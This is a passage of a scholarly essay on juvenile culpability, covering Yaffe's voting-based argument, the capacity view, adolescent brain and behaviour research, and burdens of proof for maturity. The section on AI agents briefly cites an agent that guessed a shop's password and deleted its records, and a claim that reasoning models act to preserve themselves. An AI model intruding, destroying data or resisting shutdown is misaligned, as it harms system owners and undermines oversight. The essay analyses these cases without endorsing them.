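The two views differ on a 17-year-old with an ordinary adult's judgment and self-control. On the capacity view, this offender deserves full blame in principle. Morse defends that view and accepts this result, and he thinks Simmons was presumably fully responsible. He would have courts individually assess juveniles charged with the most serious crimes, under a strong presumption of leniency that the prosecutor would have to overcome. Yaffe would give the mature 17-year-old a lighter sentence without any assessment.

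But Yaffe's argument protects 17-year-olds only while the voting age stays at eighteen. De Marco (2019), in a review of *The Age of Culpability*, imagines a country that lowers it to seventeen. Yaffe's answer is that development also affects culpability, so most of the new voters would still have a claim to leniency. De Marco points out that this doesn't help a 17-year-old who is already as developed as an adult, though Yaffe had called it "morally intolerable" to deny such a person a break. De Marco also describes two friends, born a day apart, who rob a liquor store on the older one's eighteenth birthday. Neither has had a chance to vote in an election, yet only the younger gets the reduction.

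Applied consistently, the capacity view seems to excuse a 30-year-old with the self-control of a typical 15-year-old to the same degree as the 15-year-old, but the law rarely does so. Morse observes that impulsiveness is neither a defense for an adult nor a standard reason for a lighter sentence, and he is inclined to think it should count for both ages or neither. On Yaffe's view, a 30-year-old who can vote gets no reduction on political grounds, though weak self-control might reduce blame in some other way.

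In *Youth as Moral Opportunity*, Ewing (2025) argues that a 15-year-old has a claim to leniency that an equally immature 30-year-old lacks, and that the capacity view can't explain this difference. Ewing's explanation is that society owes young people special opportunities to develop their moral capacities, and a 15-year-old hasn't yet received them all. This distinguishes the two, but it also suggests that a 30-year-old who grew up in severe neglect, and never received those opportunities, has at least as good a complaint as the teenager.

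The third robber is a foreigner who has lived in the country for years, with normal adult capacities and no vote. The capacity view does not reduce this robber's responsibility. Yaffe's premises appear to require a reduction, which few people would accept. Yaffe answers that foreigners submit to the law by choosing to come. In *Legal Reasons, Legal Desert, Legal Culpability*, Yaffe (2020) says more exactly that visitors and immigrants are not entitled to raise the objection that they had no say, although it would be valid if they were.

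Brink replies that a state could likewise announce that adult penalties are a condition of committing a crime, and treat every juvenile who commits one as having agreed to them. Nobody would take that agreement seriously. Yaffe has a partial reply, because people can choose to move to a country but not to be born in one. But a resident whose parents brought them as a baby didn't choose to move.

The last robber is a 40-year-old who lost the right to vote after an earlier burglary. The capacity view again gives no reduction. According to Brink, Yaffe is willing to treat disenfranchised felons much as he treats juveniles. Oddly, this robber would then deserve less punishment than a first offender who can still vote, although courts usually punish repeat offenders more. Brink doesn't see why the argument about consent should apply to foreigners and not to felons, who also made a choice when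 they broke the law.

### How much a vote could matter

Even if having a say affects legal reasons, it may affect them very little. Husak (2018), in a review of *The Age of Culpability*, argues that a law against murder adds nothing to the reasons not to murder, because it only recognizes an existing moral reason. Simmons had the same overwhelming reason not to throw Shirley Crook off a bridge as any adult.

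Yaffe answers with the principle of legality, which allows the state to punish only what the law prohibited at the time. Husak illustrates it with a British husband who raped his wife in 1990, when, according to Husak, this was not yet a crime. Everyone agrees that a court could not lawfully have punished him. Yaffe thinks punishing him would also have been morally wrong, and infers that legal reasons, not moral ones, determine what punishment the state may impose. Husak is unsure whether it would have been morally wrong, but says that even if it would, a later ban doesn't give husbands a stronger reason not to rape. I think this reply succeeds, because the principle of legality explains why punishment requires an existing law but leaves open whether that law gives some people stronger reasons to obey than others.

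Brink also objects that if children have weaker reasons to refrain from murder, then a murder by a child is less wrong than one by an adult. The ordinary view is that the two murders are equally wrong but the child is less responsible. Brink's objection is that Yaffe lowers W (wrongness) in the formula above when he should lower R (responsibility).

Morse questions how much leniency the lack of a vote can justify. Children can't vote at all, so if having a say matters a great deal, their sentences should be far lighter than they are now. If it matters only a little, it can't explain much of the leniency they already get. Morse is also unpersuaded by the example of the girls and boys. English law on killings committed after a loss of self-control already compares the defendant with a person of the same sex and age, so a rule that distinguishes between the sexes is at least conceivable. All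 but one of the students in Morse's seminar rejected Yaffe's intuition that every juvenile must get a break. One seminar is weak evidence, but Yaffe offers no better evidence that people share the intuition.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, whom Ewing quotes, doubts that adults have much say either. Almost all criminal law was in place, in substance, before today's adults came to live under it. Many adults also have little political power, and the idea that they all deserve lighter sentences is much less intuitive than the idea that children do. Ewing adds that in a country where nobody votes, teenagers would still seem to deserve more leniency than adults, and their lack of a vote couldn't be the reason.

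Given these objections, the capacity view explains blame better than Yaffe's view does, though it does not better explain a rigid line at eighteen. Part of Yaffe's idea still bears on the state's authority over juveniles. Kelly (2020), in *Comments on Gideon Yaffe, The Age of Culpability*, rejects his use of desert and legal reasons but agrees that people without political power are less accountable to the criminal justice authorities. Brink likewise allows that juveniles' lack of a vote may weaken the state's authority to punish them as adults, whatever they deserve.

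### Extending the two views to AI agents

Brink and Yaffe write about people and do not extend their arguments to AI agents. On the capacity view, an investigator studying the agent that guessed the bicycle shop's password and deleted its records would ask whether the agent could recognize that the intrusion was forbidden, whether it could act on that knowledge while pursuing its task, and whether its instructions left it another way to finish. The agent would bear more responsibility the greater these abilities were.

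The gap between understanding a rule (the cognitive part) and controlling one's conduct (the volitional part) might be even wider in AI agents than in teenagers. An agent could accurately explain the law on computer intrusion and then break into a system anyway. A high score on a law exam would therefore be weak evidence of how much responsibility the agent should bear.

All this assumes that the agent can be responsible at all. A thermostat doesn't become slightly to blame when it gets a better sensor. If R is zero for an AI agent because it is the wrong kind of thing to blame, extra ability won't raise R. The agent's abilities would then matter only to the people around it, for example in deciding what the marketing firm should have expected.

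On Yaffe's view, even an AI agent with better judgment than the judge would have a claim to leniency, and a larger one than a child's, because it has less say over the law than any child. It has no vote and, unlike a 16-year-old, no free-speech rights of its own. Yaffe's answer about foreigners wouldn't remove that claim, because the agent didn't choose to come under the law. His reason for denying children the vote also has a parallel for AI agents. A developer shapes a model's values at least as thoroughly as parents shape a child's, so giving models votes would in effect give the developer extra votes.

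The question of leniency doesn't yet arise for AI agents, though, because no law currently places duties on them, as O'Keefe pointed out. They therefore have no legal reasons to undervalue, and on Yaffe's definition they can't be criminally culpable. Yaffe's argument would start to matter if a legislature gave them duties, because they would then have to answer to rules they had no part in making, which is the complaint he makes on behalf of children. Whether anyone should take that complaint seriously for AI agents depends, again, on whether they can be responsible for anything.

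### Whether language models can be responsible

Giving sensible ethical advice does not show that a model can be responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, distinguishes moral competence from moral agency. Moral competence is the ability to identify morally relevant considerations and reach appropriate judgments, while moral agency is the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. Good advice is evidence only of competence, and only in a limited sense, because according to the overview, current models lack the motivation and concern for others that a stronger sense of competence would require.

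*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues for treating models as agents, starting from functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief or desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Critics object that language models only predict the next word. Sekatskaya replies that this confuses the task a model was trained on with the mechanism that training produced, since the best way to predict text may be to build an internal model of the world. As evidence, Sekatskaya cites work by Gurnee and colleagues on an internal workspace where advanced models solve multi-step problems before any text appears.

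Sekatskaya combines this with compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even though it has causes, if the causes are of the right kind. Usually this means that the process behind the action responds to reasons. A system passes a weak version of this test if it would have acted differently given some sufficient reason to do so. Sekatskaya concludes that current reasoning models that pass this test and also act to preserve themselves are "emergent agents". Fully free and intentional action would also require continuity over time and a stable personality, which Sekatskaya expects only of more advanced models. So even this favorable account places today's models below a responsible adult.

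Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that AI agents are not on the scale of responsibility at all. Keshet holds that a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer showing 22°C can do neither. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's output likewise has meaning only because people interpret it. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. Developers can make its answers vary by having it pick words partly at random, but Keshet does not count this as choice.

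Keshet accepts the compatibilist test but says that models fail it because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern their behavior. This is the weakest step, since a process might be statistical and also respond to reasons, much as an electrochemical brain does. Keshet also describes training as predicting human text, with sampling only afterwards, but developers now also train reasoning models on their own sampled answers. The point about commitment is harder to answer. Someone who breaks a promise can be reminded of it a week later and asked to explain, but a model with no record of the conversation can't answer for it in that way. Sekatskaya comes close to conceding this by requiring continuity over time.

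Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that to be responsible is to hold a position in a human practice, in which other people can challenge what you say, penalize you and make you bear the consequences. Fenoglio therefore rejects the search for abilities that would make a system responsible. On this view, no test of a system's behavior could show that it holds such a position, so a more capable model is no closer to being responsible than a less capable one. If Fenoglio is right, an AI's responsibility can't be graded by its capacities, however well they are measured.

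Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position of this kind. If they did, someone would have to decide which systems should get it, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide that without considering ability. Adults don't hold a child to a promise until the child can understand and keep one.

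## Measuring maturity with behavior tests and brain scans

On the capacity view, a court or legislature needs to know how far young people's judgment and self-control fall short of adults'. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this for decades. Depending on the study, maturity arrives at about 16, between 18 and 20, in the mid-twenties or in the early thirties. The figures differ because the researchers measured different things and used different criteria for when development has finished.

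### Tests, games and scans

Reasoning tests are the most familiar tools. A participant repeats strings of digits, lists as many words of one kind as possible, or solves logic puzzles, usually alone in a quiet room.

Other tests measure executive function, the abilities that keep behavior directed at a goal, including holding back an automatic response, keeping information in mind and planning. In the antisaccade test, a light appears on one side of a screen and the participant has to look the other way, despite a strong reflex to look at the light. In the Stroop test, the participant sees a word such as "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink color. Researchers score both accuracy and speed.

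Risk tasks offer a reward for taking a chance. In a driving game, for example, a player who keeps going at a yellow light saves time but loses more if the car crashes. Researchers can also run the game with the player's friends watching. They also use questionnaires that ask how often people act without thinking, give in to friends or plan ahead.

Structural brain scans show the size and thickness of brain regions. Diffusion scans track how water moves through brain tissue, and software uses that movement to reconstruct the fibers connecting the regions. Functional scans detect changes in blood flow while someone plays a game or lies still, and researchers treat those changes as a sign of brain activity. No scanner measures self-control directly, so researchers first need a behavioral test of it, and then they look for brain features that correlate with the scores.

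### The dual-systems model

Much of this research tests the dual-systems model. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, attribute teenage risk-taking to two brain systems that develop on different timetables. One responds to rewards and emotions, and becomes especially responsive in adolescence. It lies mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The other controls impulses and matures slowly. It relies on the outer prefrontal cortex and some regions further back. So for several years, teenagers are strongly drawn to rewards but can't yet resist them as well as adults can.

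The model predicts that sensation seeking, the appetite for excitement, rises in the early teens and falls later, while self-control increases gradually and levels off in adulthood.

*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (Mercurio, García-López and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known driving experiment in which adolescents took more risks with their peers than alone, while adults took similar risks in both conditions. In a later version conducted in a brain scanner, the presence of peers also increased activity in adolescents' reward regions.

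Researchers scanned the brains of 28 adolescents aged 15 to 17 while they played a gambling game and took a test that required them to hold back responses. When the teenagers took risks in front of peers, activity rose in regions that process reward, but the peers had little effect on the regions that usually exercise control. The researchers concluded that peers make a risk more attractive without reducing the capacity for self-control. If that is right, peer pressure looks more like a strong temptation than a failure of control, and criminal law seldom excuses adults because they were strongly tempted. The sample is too small to settle the matter, though.

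Critics also call the model too simple and say it neglects how the two systems affect each other. A more serious problem is that the model describes how one person changes, but most of the evidence compares people of different ages. *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* (2021) looked at development within individuals and found three typical paths, none of which followed the full pattern the model predicts. On one path, impulse control overtook sensation seeking from late adolescence, as the model predicts. Another partly fitted a close variant of the model in which the two end up roughly equal. The model may therefore fit teenagers on average but not fit very many of them individually.

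### Reasoning at 16, self-control in the twenties

Laurence Steinberg and four co-authors published the most influential comparison of reasoning and self-control in 2009. They tested more than 900 Americans aged 10 to 30. Scores on tests of memory and similar abilities improved until about age 16, then levelled off. Psychosocial maturity, which they assessed with questionnaires about impulsiveness, peers, risk and the future, kept rising into the twenties. So a 16-year-old could reason about as well as an adult and still be noticeably more impulsive.

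One possible explanation for teenage recklessness was that permissive societies teach it. Most research came from the United States and a few Western European countries, especially the Netherlands, and Americans and the Dutch are both relatively tolerant of self-indulgence. Many Asian families expect self-control from young children and treat the teenage years as a time to prepare for adult life. If the cultural explanation is right, teenage recklessness should be weaker or absent in stricter societies.

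In *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017) measured sensation seeking and self-regulation in 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Each participant completed a two-hour session of computer tasks and questionnaires. Sensation seeking rose to a peak at 19 and then declined. Self-regulation improved steadily and leveled off between 23 and 26. The curves were steeper in some countries than in others but had much the same shape.

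This makes a purely American or Dutch explanation hard to believe. It doesn't prove a biological one, because teenagers in all eleven countries also share some experiences, such as gaining independence from their parents. The researchers tested each participant only once, so they compared 15-year-olds with 25-year-olds rather than following the same people over time. They recruited volunteers in and around cities through flyers, schools, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth. The participants' parents had on average some college education, whereas many teenagers who end up in juvenile court grew up with fewer advantages.

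*Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (2019) repeated the 2009 comparison with 5,227 people from the same international project. Cognitive capacity again reached adult levels at around 16 and psychosocial maturity only after 18, a difference the researchers called a "maturity gap". This extends the American result to other countries, but Steinberg worked on both projects, so it is not an independent replication.

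### Executive function at 18 to 20

Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023) used much more data in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* and found that development ends earlier than many people expect. They combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Two of the datasets followed the same people over several visits. The four datasets supplied 23 measures from 17 tests, including the antisaccade and Stroop tests.

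Earlier researchers had often assumed that development follows a straight line or a simple curve, which makes it hard to tell when development stops. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues instead estimated the shape from the data. They calculated the slope of each curve at every tenth of a year and looked for the age at which they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

On nearly all the measures, performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95 percent of the improvement in accuracy and almost all of the improvement in speed came before age 18. Most of the change on any one test reflected a general ability that the other tests also measured, so the result doesn't depend much on which tests the study included.

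This is the best evidence against the popular claim that self-control isn't fully developed until 25. But the researchers deliberately used emotionally neutral tests, so nobody was angry, frightened or being urged on by friends. The sample was also uneven. About 85 percent of the people came from a Philadelphia study that included nobody over 22, so the data on older adults came from the smaller studies.

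### Brain wiring into the thirties

Studies of the brain give later and more varied ages. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, analyzed 3,802 diffusion scans from nine datasets covering people from birth to age 90. They treated each brain as a network of 90 regions and calculated a dozen measures of its organization, such as how short the routes between regions were and how easily the network divided into separate clusters.

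Eleven of these measures changed with age. The researchers averaged them for each year of life and used software to turn the averages into a path through a three-dimensional space. The path depends on the software's settings, so they produced 968 versions and counted how often the path changed direction at each age. The ages that stood out were about 9, 32, 66 and 83. The change near 9 appeared 241 times and the one near 32 only 97 times, but the largest overall shift between the periods before and after was at 32.

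The researchers labeled the period from 9 to 32 "adolescence". The label means only that the network was changing in a consistent direction, with routes between regions becoming more efficient. Efficiency peaked at about 29 and then declined for the rest of life, so the turning point at 32 reflects this decline as much as the end of development. *Scientists identify five ages of the human brain over a lifetime* (Lewsey, 2025), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, quotes Mousley as placing the end of adolescent-like changes in the early thirties "based purely on neural architecture". The researchers did not test whether judgment or self-control changed at the same ages, and they warn that the turning points depend partly on the type of curve they fitted.

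The age at which the brain appears mature depends on what is measured. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* examined a sign of myelination, which coats nerve fibers in a fatty layer and speeds up their signals. That sign leveled off at about age 37. Functional scans also show changes in the twenties. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a study that compared which parts of the brain were active together in children, adolescents and young adults, whose average ages were about 11, 15 and 22. The patterns were spread out in children and began to look concentrated only in the young adults. They changed most in networks involved in social and emotional life.

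### Why the ages differ

Part of the explanation is that different abilities mature at different ages, just as people reach their full height before their bones reach full density. A 17-year-old may be as good as an adult at a memory test, slightly worse at suppressing a reflex and much worse at ignoring a dare.

The amount of emotion in the test also affects the results. Reviewing earlier work, Steinberg and colleagues reported that self-control may reach adult levels at around 15 in calm conditions, but not until closer to the mid-twenties when the task is demanding or emotionally arousing. This may explain why Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, who used only neutral tests, found an earlier plateau than the eleven-country study did.

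Some of the disagreement is statistical. A researcher who says that reasoning is mature at 16 usually means that the study detected no reliable improvement after that age. Larger studies can detect smaller improvements. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising between 18 and 20, but only about a sixth as fast as between 10 and 15. A study of 900 people could easily have missed that gain and put maturity earlier. With enough participants, someone might find a tiny improvement at 23, but it would be odd to base a legal age limit on that.

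These studies compare young people with the average adult, which doesn't measure blame because the law doesn't require anyone to have average self-control. About half of all adults score below the adult average on any of these tests, and courts still hold them fully responsible. A court would need to know whether a 16-year-old had enough self-control for full blame to be fair, and researchers can't determine how much is enough by collecting more data.

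### The American Psychological Association's two positions

Because these abilities mature at different ages, psychologists can describe the same teenager as mature in one case and immature in another. In *Roper*, Justice Scalia accused the American Psychological Association of contradicting itself in this way. He was referring to its earlier position in *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), which concerned a law that required doctors to notify both parents before a minor's abortion.

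Steinberg and his co-authors wrote their 2009 article partly as a reply. They argued that a girl deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and can consult a doctor or another adult, so she can use her reasoning ability, which is close to an adult's. Teenagers more often commit crimes on impulse and in groups, where self-control and resistance to peers matter more. The 2019 analysis likewise recommended a lower legal age where reasoning matters most and a higher one where psychosocial maturity does.

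This reply shows that the two positions are compatible in principle. People can mature earlier in some abilities than in others, and the law already lets them drive, vote and drink at different ages. But the reply doesn't fully answer Scalia's objection. In the data, reasoning reaches adult levels at about 16, whereas the Association had vouched for 14- and 15-year-olds. The 2009 study also came after both briefs, so it can't have been the Association's reason for taking either position.

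The reply also fits some crimes better than others. If it is right, the important difference is between deciding calmly and deciding under pressure. But a pregnant 15-year-old with a frightened boyfriend and angry parents may be under a great deal of pressure, while Simmons planned his crime in advance, which looks closer to a calm decision. A defender of the reply could say that psychosocial maturity includes regard for the future, and that a boy who plans a murder because he expects to get away with it shows very little of that regard. This is plausible, but adults who plan murders often show very little regard for the future too.

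### Morse and Maroney on evidence from the brain

Morse supports gentler treatment of young offenders but thinks that brain research has added almost nothing to the case for it. In 2006 he coined "Brain Overclaim Syndrome", a mock illness of people who draw legal conclusions that brain findings don't support. Morse (2013), in *Brain Overclaim Redux*, reports that the syndrome is still widespread.

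His main argument is that the law defines responsibility by what people do and think. Courts ask whether a defendant intended to kill, understood the act or could control it, and a brain has no intentions for a scanner to find. A difference between teenage and adult brains therefore matters legally only if it is evidence about behavior or mental states. If teenagers had very different brains from adults but controlled themselves just as well, nobody would think them less to blame. Researchers usually find these brain differences by starting from behavior they have already identified, such as impulsiveness, so the scan can be no more reliable as evidence than the behavioral test behind it.

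Morse adds that researchers tend to compare people who clearly have some condition with people who clearly don't. Courts mostly need help with borderline cases, where the brains will look most alike.

He also objected that the studies were small, relied heavily on college students and were seldom replicated. He cited researchers who scanned a dead salmon and found apparently significant brain activity, an example of how easily careless analysis can produce a false result.

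The complaint about small studies is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2013. Mousley and colleagues analyzed thousands of scans, and Ramírez-Rivera and Martínez-González (2026), in *Neurodevelopmental justice*, cite charts of brain growth based on more than 100,000 people. But functional studies of teenagers making choices can still be as small as the one with 28 participants. The larger studies also don't provide a clear boundary between adolescents and adults. Ramírez-Rivera and Martínez-González say the charts show gradual change with a large overlap between the two groups, and they warn against calling the differences "fundamental", as Justice Kagan did in her *Miller* opinion.

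When behavior tests and brain scans both show development continuing past 18, it is harder to dismiss teenage impulsiveness as a bad attitude and easier to believe that much of it will pass. This supports *Roper*'s argument about unformed character. But the evidence that most young offenders stop offending supports that argument more directly, so Morse is right that the legal case does not need the scans.

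In *The False Promise of Adolescent Brain Science in Juvenile Justice*, Terry Maroney (2009) made the first systematic attempt to collect cases in which defense lawyers used the science in court, and found that most of their arguments failed. Some judges cited the research with approval, but it did not appear to have decided the outcome of any case.

The main reason was that the science did not answer the legal question. In law, a defendant intends a result if he wants it or knows that it will follow. Some lawyers argued, for example, that a teenager with an immature brain could not have formed the intent required for a serious crime, but a boy who shoots someone in a burst of anger may be thinking very badly and still want the victim to die. Research on group averages also couldn't show what a particular boy had intended.

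Maroney found that judges tended to accept or discount the science based on what they already believed about young offenders. Prosecutors could also use the science. In the case of Omar Khadr, a 15-year-old held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay, a military prosecutor questioned a defense expert about brain development, trying to show that Khadr was fully responsible. Maroney also warned that making the brain the standard could threaten young people's autonomy. If a 16-year-old is less responsible for a robbery because her brain is still developing, someone will argue that she is also unfit to decide about an abortion.

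Her survey predates *Graham* and *Miller*, in which the Supreme Court did mention brain research, and some state courts have since relied on it to protect offenders over eighteen. But these decisions mostly fit her conclusion. She thought the science could play a small part when legislatures or courts make general rules about young people, because it describes them as a group.

### Whether laboratory tests predict crime

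The doubts about brain scans matter more because it is unclear how well behavior tests measure conduct outside the laboratory. Morse points out that scores on tests of executive function explain only a small part of the differences in people's everyday conduct. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same trait often correlate only weakly. Someone who reports being impulsive may do well on a computer test of impulse control. If two measures of self-control give different results for the same person, at least one of them is probably a poor guide to whether that person will lose control in a fight.

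The strongest evidence for a link is timing. Mercurio and colleagues report that antisocial behavior peaks between ages 17 and 19, and sensation seeking in the eleven-country study peaked at 19. They also report that adolescents usually offend in groups and adults usually offend alone, which fits the experiments with peers. But in their late teens, young people also get cars, money and more time away from their parents, and any of these could increase crime without a change in self-control.

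Weak self-control can't fully explain youth crime, because 10-year-olds have less of it than 17-year-olds but commit far fewer serious crimes. Ramírez-Rivera and Martínez-González note that offending often peaks after many measures of brain structure have stabilized, and that most adolescents never commit a serious offense even though all of them have developing brains. They cite poverty, trauma and drug use as influences that make some young people more vulnerable.

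A defense lawyer could reply that leniency requires only that young offenders had less self-control than adults when they acted, not that anyone can predict who will commit a crime. This answers the point about 10-year-olds well, but it assumes the tests measure the kind of self-control that fails in a real crime. Driving through a simulated yellow light in front of friends is somewhat like joining a robbery because friends are going, but the player risks only a few points and can't hurt anyone. Researchers can't ethically make the test much more realistic.

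## Judging one defendant from research on groups

Even if a test measured exactly the kind of self-control that fails in a robbery, researchers would use it to compare thousands of teenagers with thousands of adults, but a judge has to sentence one teenager. Anyone who uses developmental research in a sentencing hearing therefore has to make a group-to-individual inference, which means reasoning from what is true of a group on average to what is true of one member.

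### General patterns and individual cases

*Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) describes a mismatch between the work of scientists, who look for general patterns, and that of courts, which decide particular cases. A toxicologist can establish that benzene causes leukemia, but a jury has to decide whether it caused this plaintiff's leukemia, which the toxicologist's studies were not designed to settle.

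They therefore separate two kinds of testimony: framework evidence, which describes a general pattern, and diagnostic evidence, which applies that pattern to the case at hand. In one example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. One expert testifies that, according to research, the best age for the test is between 40 and 50. The other, who has treated hundreds of women, testifies that this patient should have had one at 35. Both may be right about what they know, but a judge needs different reasons for trusting each of them.

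A court can't sensibly admit diagnostic evidence unless the general pattern is sound, because the evidence claims that an individual case fits that pattern. But a pattern can be sound even if experts can't tell whether it holds in a particular case. Psychologists have excellent evidence that stress, a visible weapon or a difference in race makes eyewitnesses less reliable. Yet almost all of them say they can't tell whether a particular witness identified the right person, or even estimate the probability.

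Judges are inconsistent about how far experts should apply group research to an individual case. In *United States v. Smith*, a federal court let an eyewitness expert explain the research but not discuss the witnesses in the case. In *State v. McLean*, a North Carolina appeals court approved the exclusion of an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses, watched them testify or visited the crime scene. The *McLean* approach favors experts who are willing to draw conclusions about a case that no one in their field knows enough to draw. The main American tests for expert evidence don't resolve the conflict, because they cover whether specialists accept a method or whether the method is valid, not how specifically an expert may discuss the individual case.

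The Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Roper* by exempting everyone under eighteen. *Miller* brought it back by calling for individual hearings.

### Why no scan or test can certify maturity

The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) states that there is "no neural signature for maturity" and no single psychological test that shows how developed a person is.

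Research on groups is hard to apply to one defendant, partly because the groups overlap. In *What Neuroscience Can and Cannot Answer*, Choi (2017) imagines researchers comparing the impulse control of ten stroke patients, all with damage to a part of the brain behind the eyes, with that of ten healthy people. The patients do worse on average, but some patients do better than some of the healthy people. Teenagers and adults overlap in the same way, so a middling score could easily come from a teenager or an adult.

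Brains also differ in how well they cope with a defect. Herbert Weinstein, an advertising executive in his sixties, confessed to killing his wife by throwing her from their twelfth-floor apartment window. Scans showed a large cyst pressing on the left side of his brain, and his lawyers planned to argue that it had made him insane. But most adults with such cysts have no symptoms. The prosecution's expert read three years of Weinstein's journals, calendars and checkbook records and found no change in how he managed his life. Weinstein had also tried to make the death look like suicide. The judge ruled the scans admissible, and Weinstein then pleaded guilty to manslaughter, so no jury weighed them. Choi, a forensic psychiatrist, advises courts to trust a defendant's behavior over the scan when the two conflict.

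A scan also can't show a defendant's brain as it was during the crime. A defense team might scan a boy a year after his arrest, while he lies still in a quiet hospital, and his brain will have changed by then. The delay could be much longer for prisoners who got new hearings under *Montgomery*. Henry Montgomery himself was about seventy in the year of the decision. Investigators can sometimes replay an AI agent's incident from saved records, but they can't recreate the situation in which a 16-year-old committed a crime, including the friends who were with him.

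Even a scan taken at the right moment would be hard to interpret. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds to threats, but it also responds when hungry people see pictures of donuts, and in one study it responded to a picture of a chrome rhinoceros. Lawyers sometimes treat amygdala activity as proof that a defendant was terrified, but it could have other causes.

### What a test result would mean

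Suppose psychologists did have a test of maturity and, to use invented figures, 80 percent of mature people got the result "mature" (the test's sensitivity) and 80 percent of immature people got the result "immature" (its specificity). How often a "mature" result was right would also depend on what share of the group was mature, so it need not be 80 percent of the time.

| In a group of 1,000 | If 20% are mature | If 60% are mature |
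|---|---|---|
| Mature people | 200 | 600 |
| Mature people who test "mature" | 160 | 480 |
| Immature people who test "mature" | 160 | 80 |
| Chance that a "mature" result is correct | 160 of 320, or 50% | 480 of 560, or about 86% |

The calculation is simpler in odds:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

A mature person is four times as likely as an immature one to get a result of "mature", so that result multiplies the odds of maturity by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 in the younger group and from 3:2 to 6:1 in the older group.

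The lowest standard of proof in American law, a preponderance of the evidence, requires a fact to be more likely than not. A 50 percent chance falls just short, so a prosecutor who had the burden of proving maturity and only this test as evidence would fail in the younger group. The older group's 86 percent easily meets the standard.

The two higher standards are "clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", and neither has an official percentage. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only when the chance of guilt exceeds ten in eleven, or about 91 percent. By that rough measure, 86 percent would not prove maturity beyond a reasonable doubt,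 though it might count as clear and convincing evidence.

A defense expert faces the same problem. In the older group, 120 of the 440 people who test "immature" are in fact mature, so an expert who called a defendant immature based on that result would be wrong about 27 percent of the time.

### Faigman and Geiser's shifting burdens

If the same evidence means less in a group where maturity is rare, the law could ask for more of it there. Faigman and Geiser (2022), in *Using Burdens of Proof to Allocate the Risk of Error*, propose this for sentencing. The burden would depend on the defendant's age at the time of the crime:

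| Age at the crime | Who has the burden | Standard of proof | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Prosecution | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The defendant was mature |
| 18–20 | Prosecution | Clear and convincing evidence | The defendant was mature |
| 21–23 | Prosecution | Preponderance of the evidence | The defendant was mature |
| 24–26 | Defendant | Clear and convincing evidence | The defendant was not mature |
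| Over 26 | Defendant | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The defendant was not mature |

The bans in *Roper* and *Graham* would stay, however mature a 17-year-old seemed.

Faigman and Geiser give two reasons for varying a burden of proof. The first is frequency, because a court should require more proof before believing a rarer fact. The second is the harm a mistake would do, which already explains most of the burdens courts use. In *Addington v. Texas*, for example, the Supreme Court chose the middle standard for committing people to mental hospitals. Confining a healthy person is a serious wrong, but releasing someone who needs treatment also does harm, so the Court did not think Blackstone's preference applied. Faigman and Geiser believe that giving a young person too long a sentence is a much worse mistake than giving one that is too short. They accept that others may disagree, so they base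 the table mainly on frequency.

A prosecutor would point to careful planning or a cover-up as signs of maturity, and the defense might point to a low IQ or extreme gullibility. The judge would decide whether the defendant was mature, using the burden of proof for that age, and then weigh that finding with everything else, such as remorse and family support. Since *Jones* requires no particular finding before a juvenile gets life without parole, a state would probably have to choose to adopt the scheme.

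No study has measured the share of "mature" people at each age. Faigman and Geiser write that some percentage is undoubtedly mature at every age and that the percentage rises through 25, but they don't give any figures. Researchers can't simply count the mature people, because the law has never settled how much self-control is enough. The age of maturity also depends on which ability is measured, since Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues put it several years earlier than the eleven-country study did. The order of the rows is well supported, but the boundaries between them could move by several years.

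Those boundaries have large effects. Suppose a judge concludes from the evidence that there is a 40 percent chance the defendant was mature. If he is 23, he counts as immature, because the prosecution has not shown that maturity was more likely than not. If he is 24, he counts as mature, because a 60 percent chance of immaturity does not meet the clear and convincing standard.

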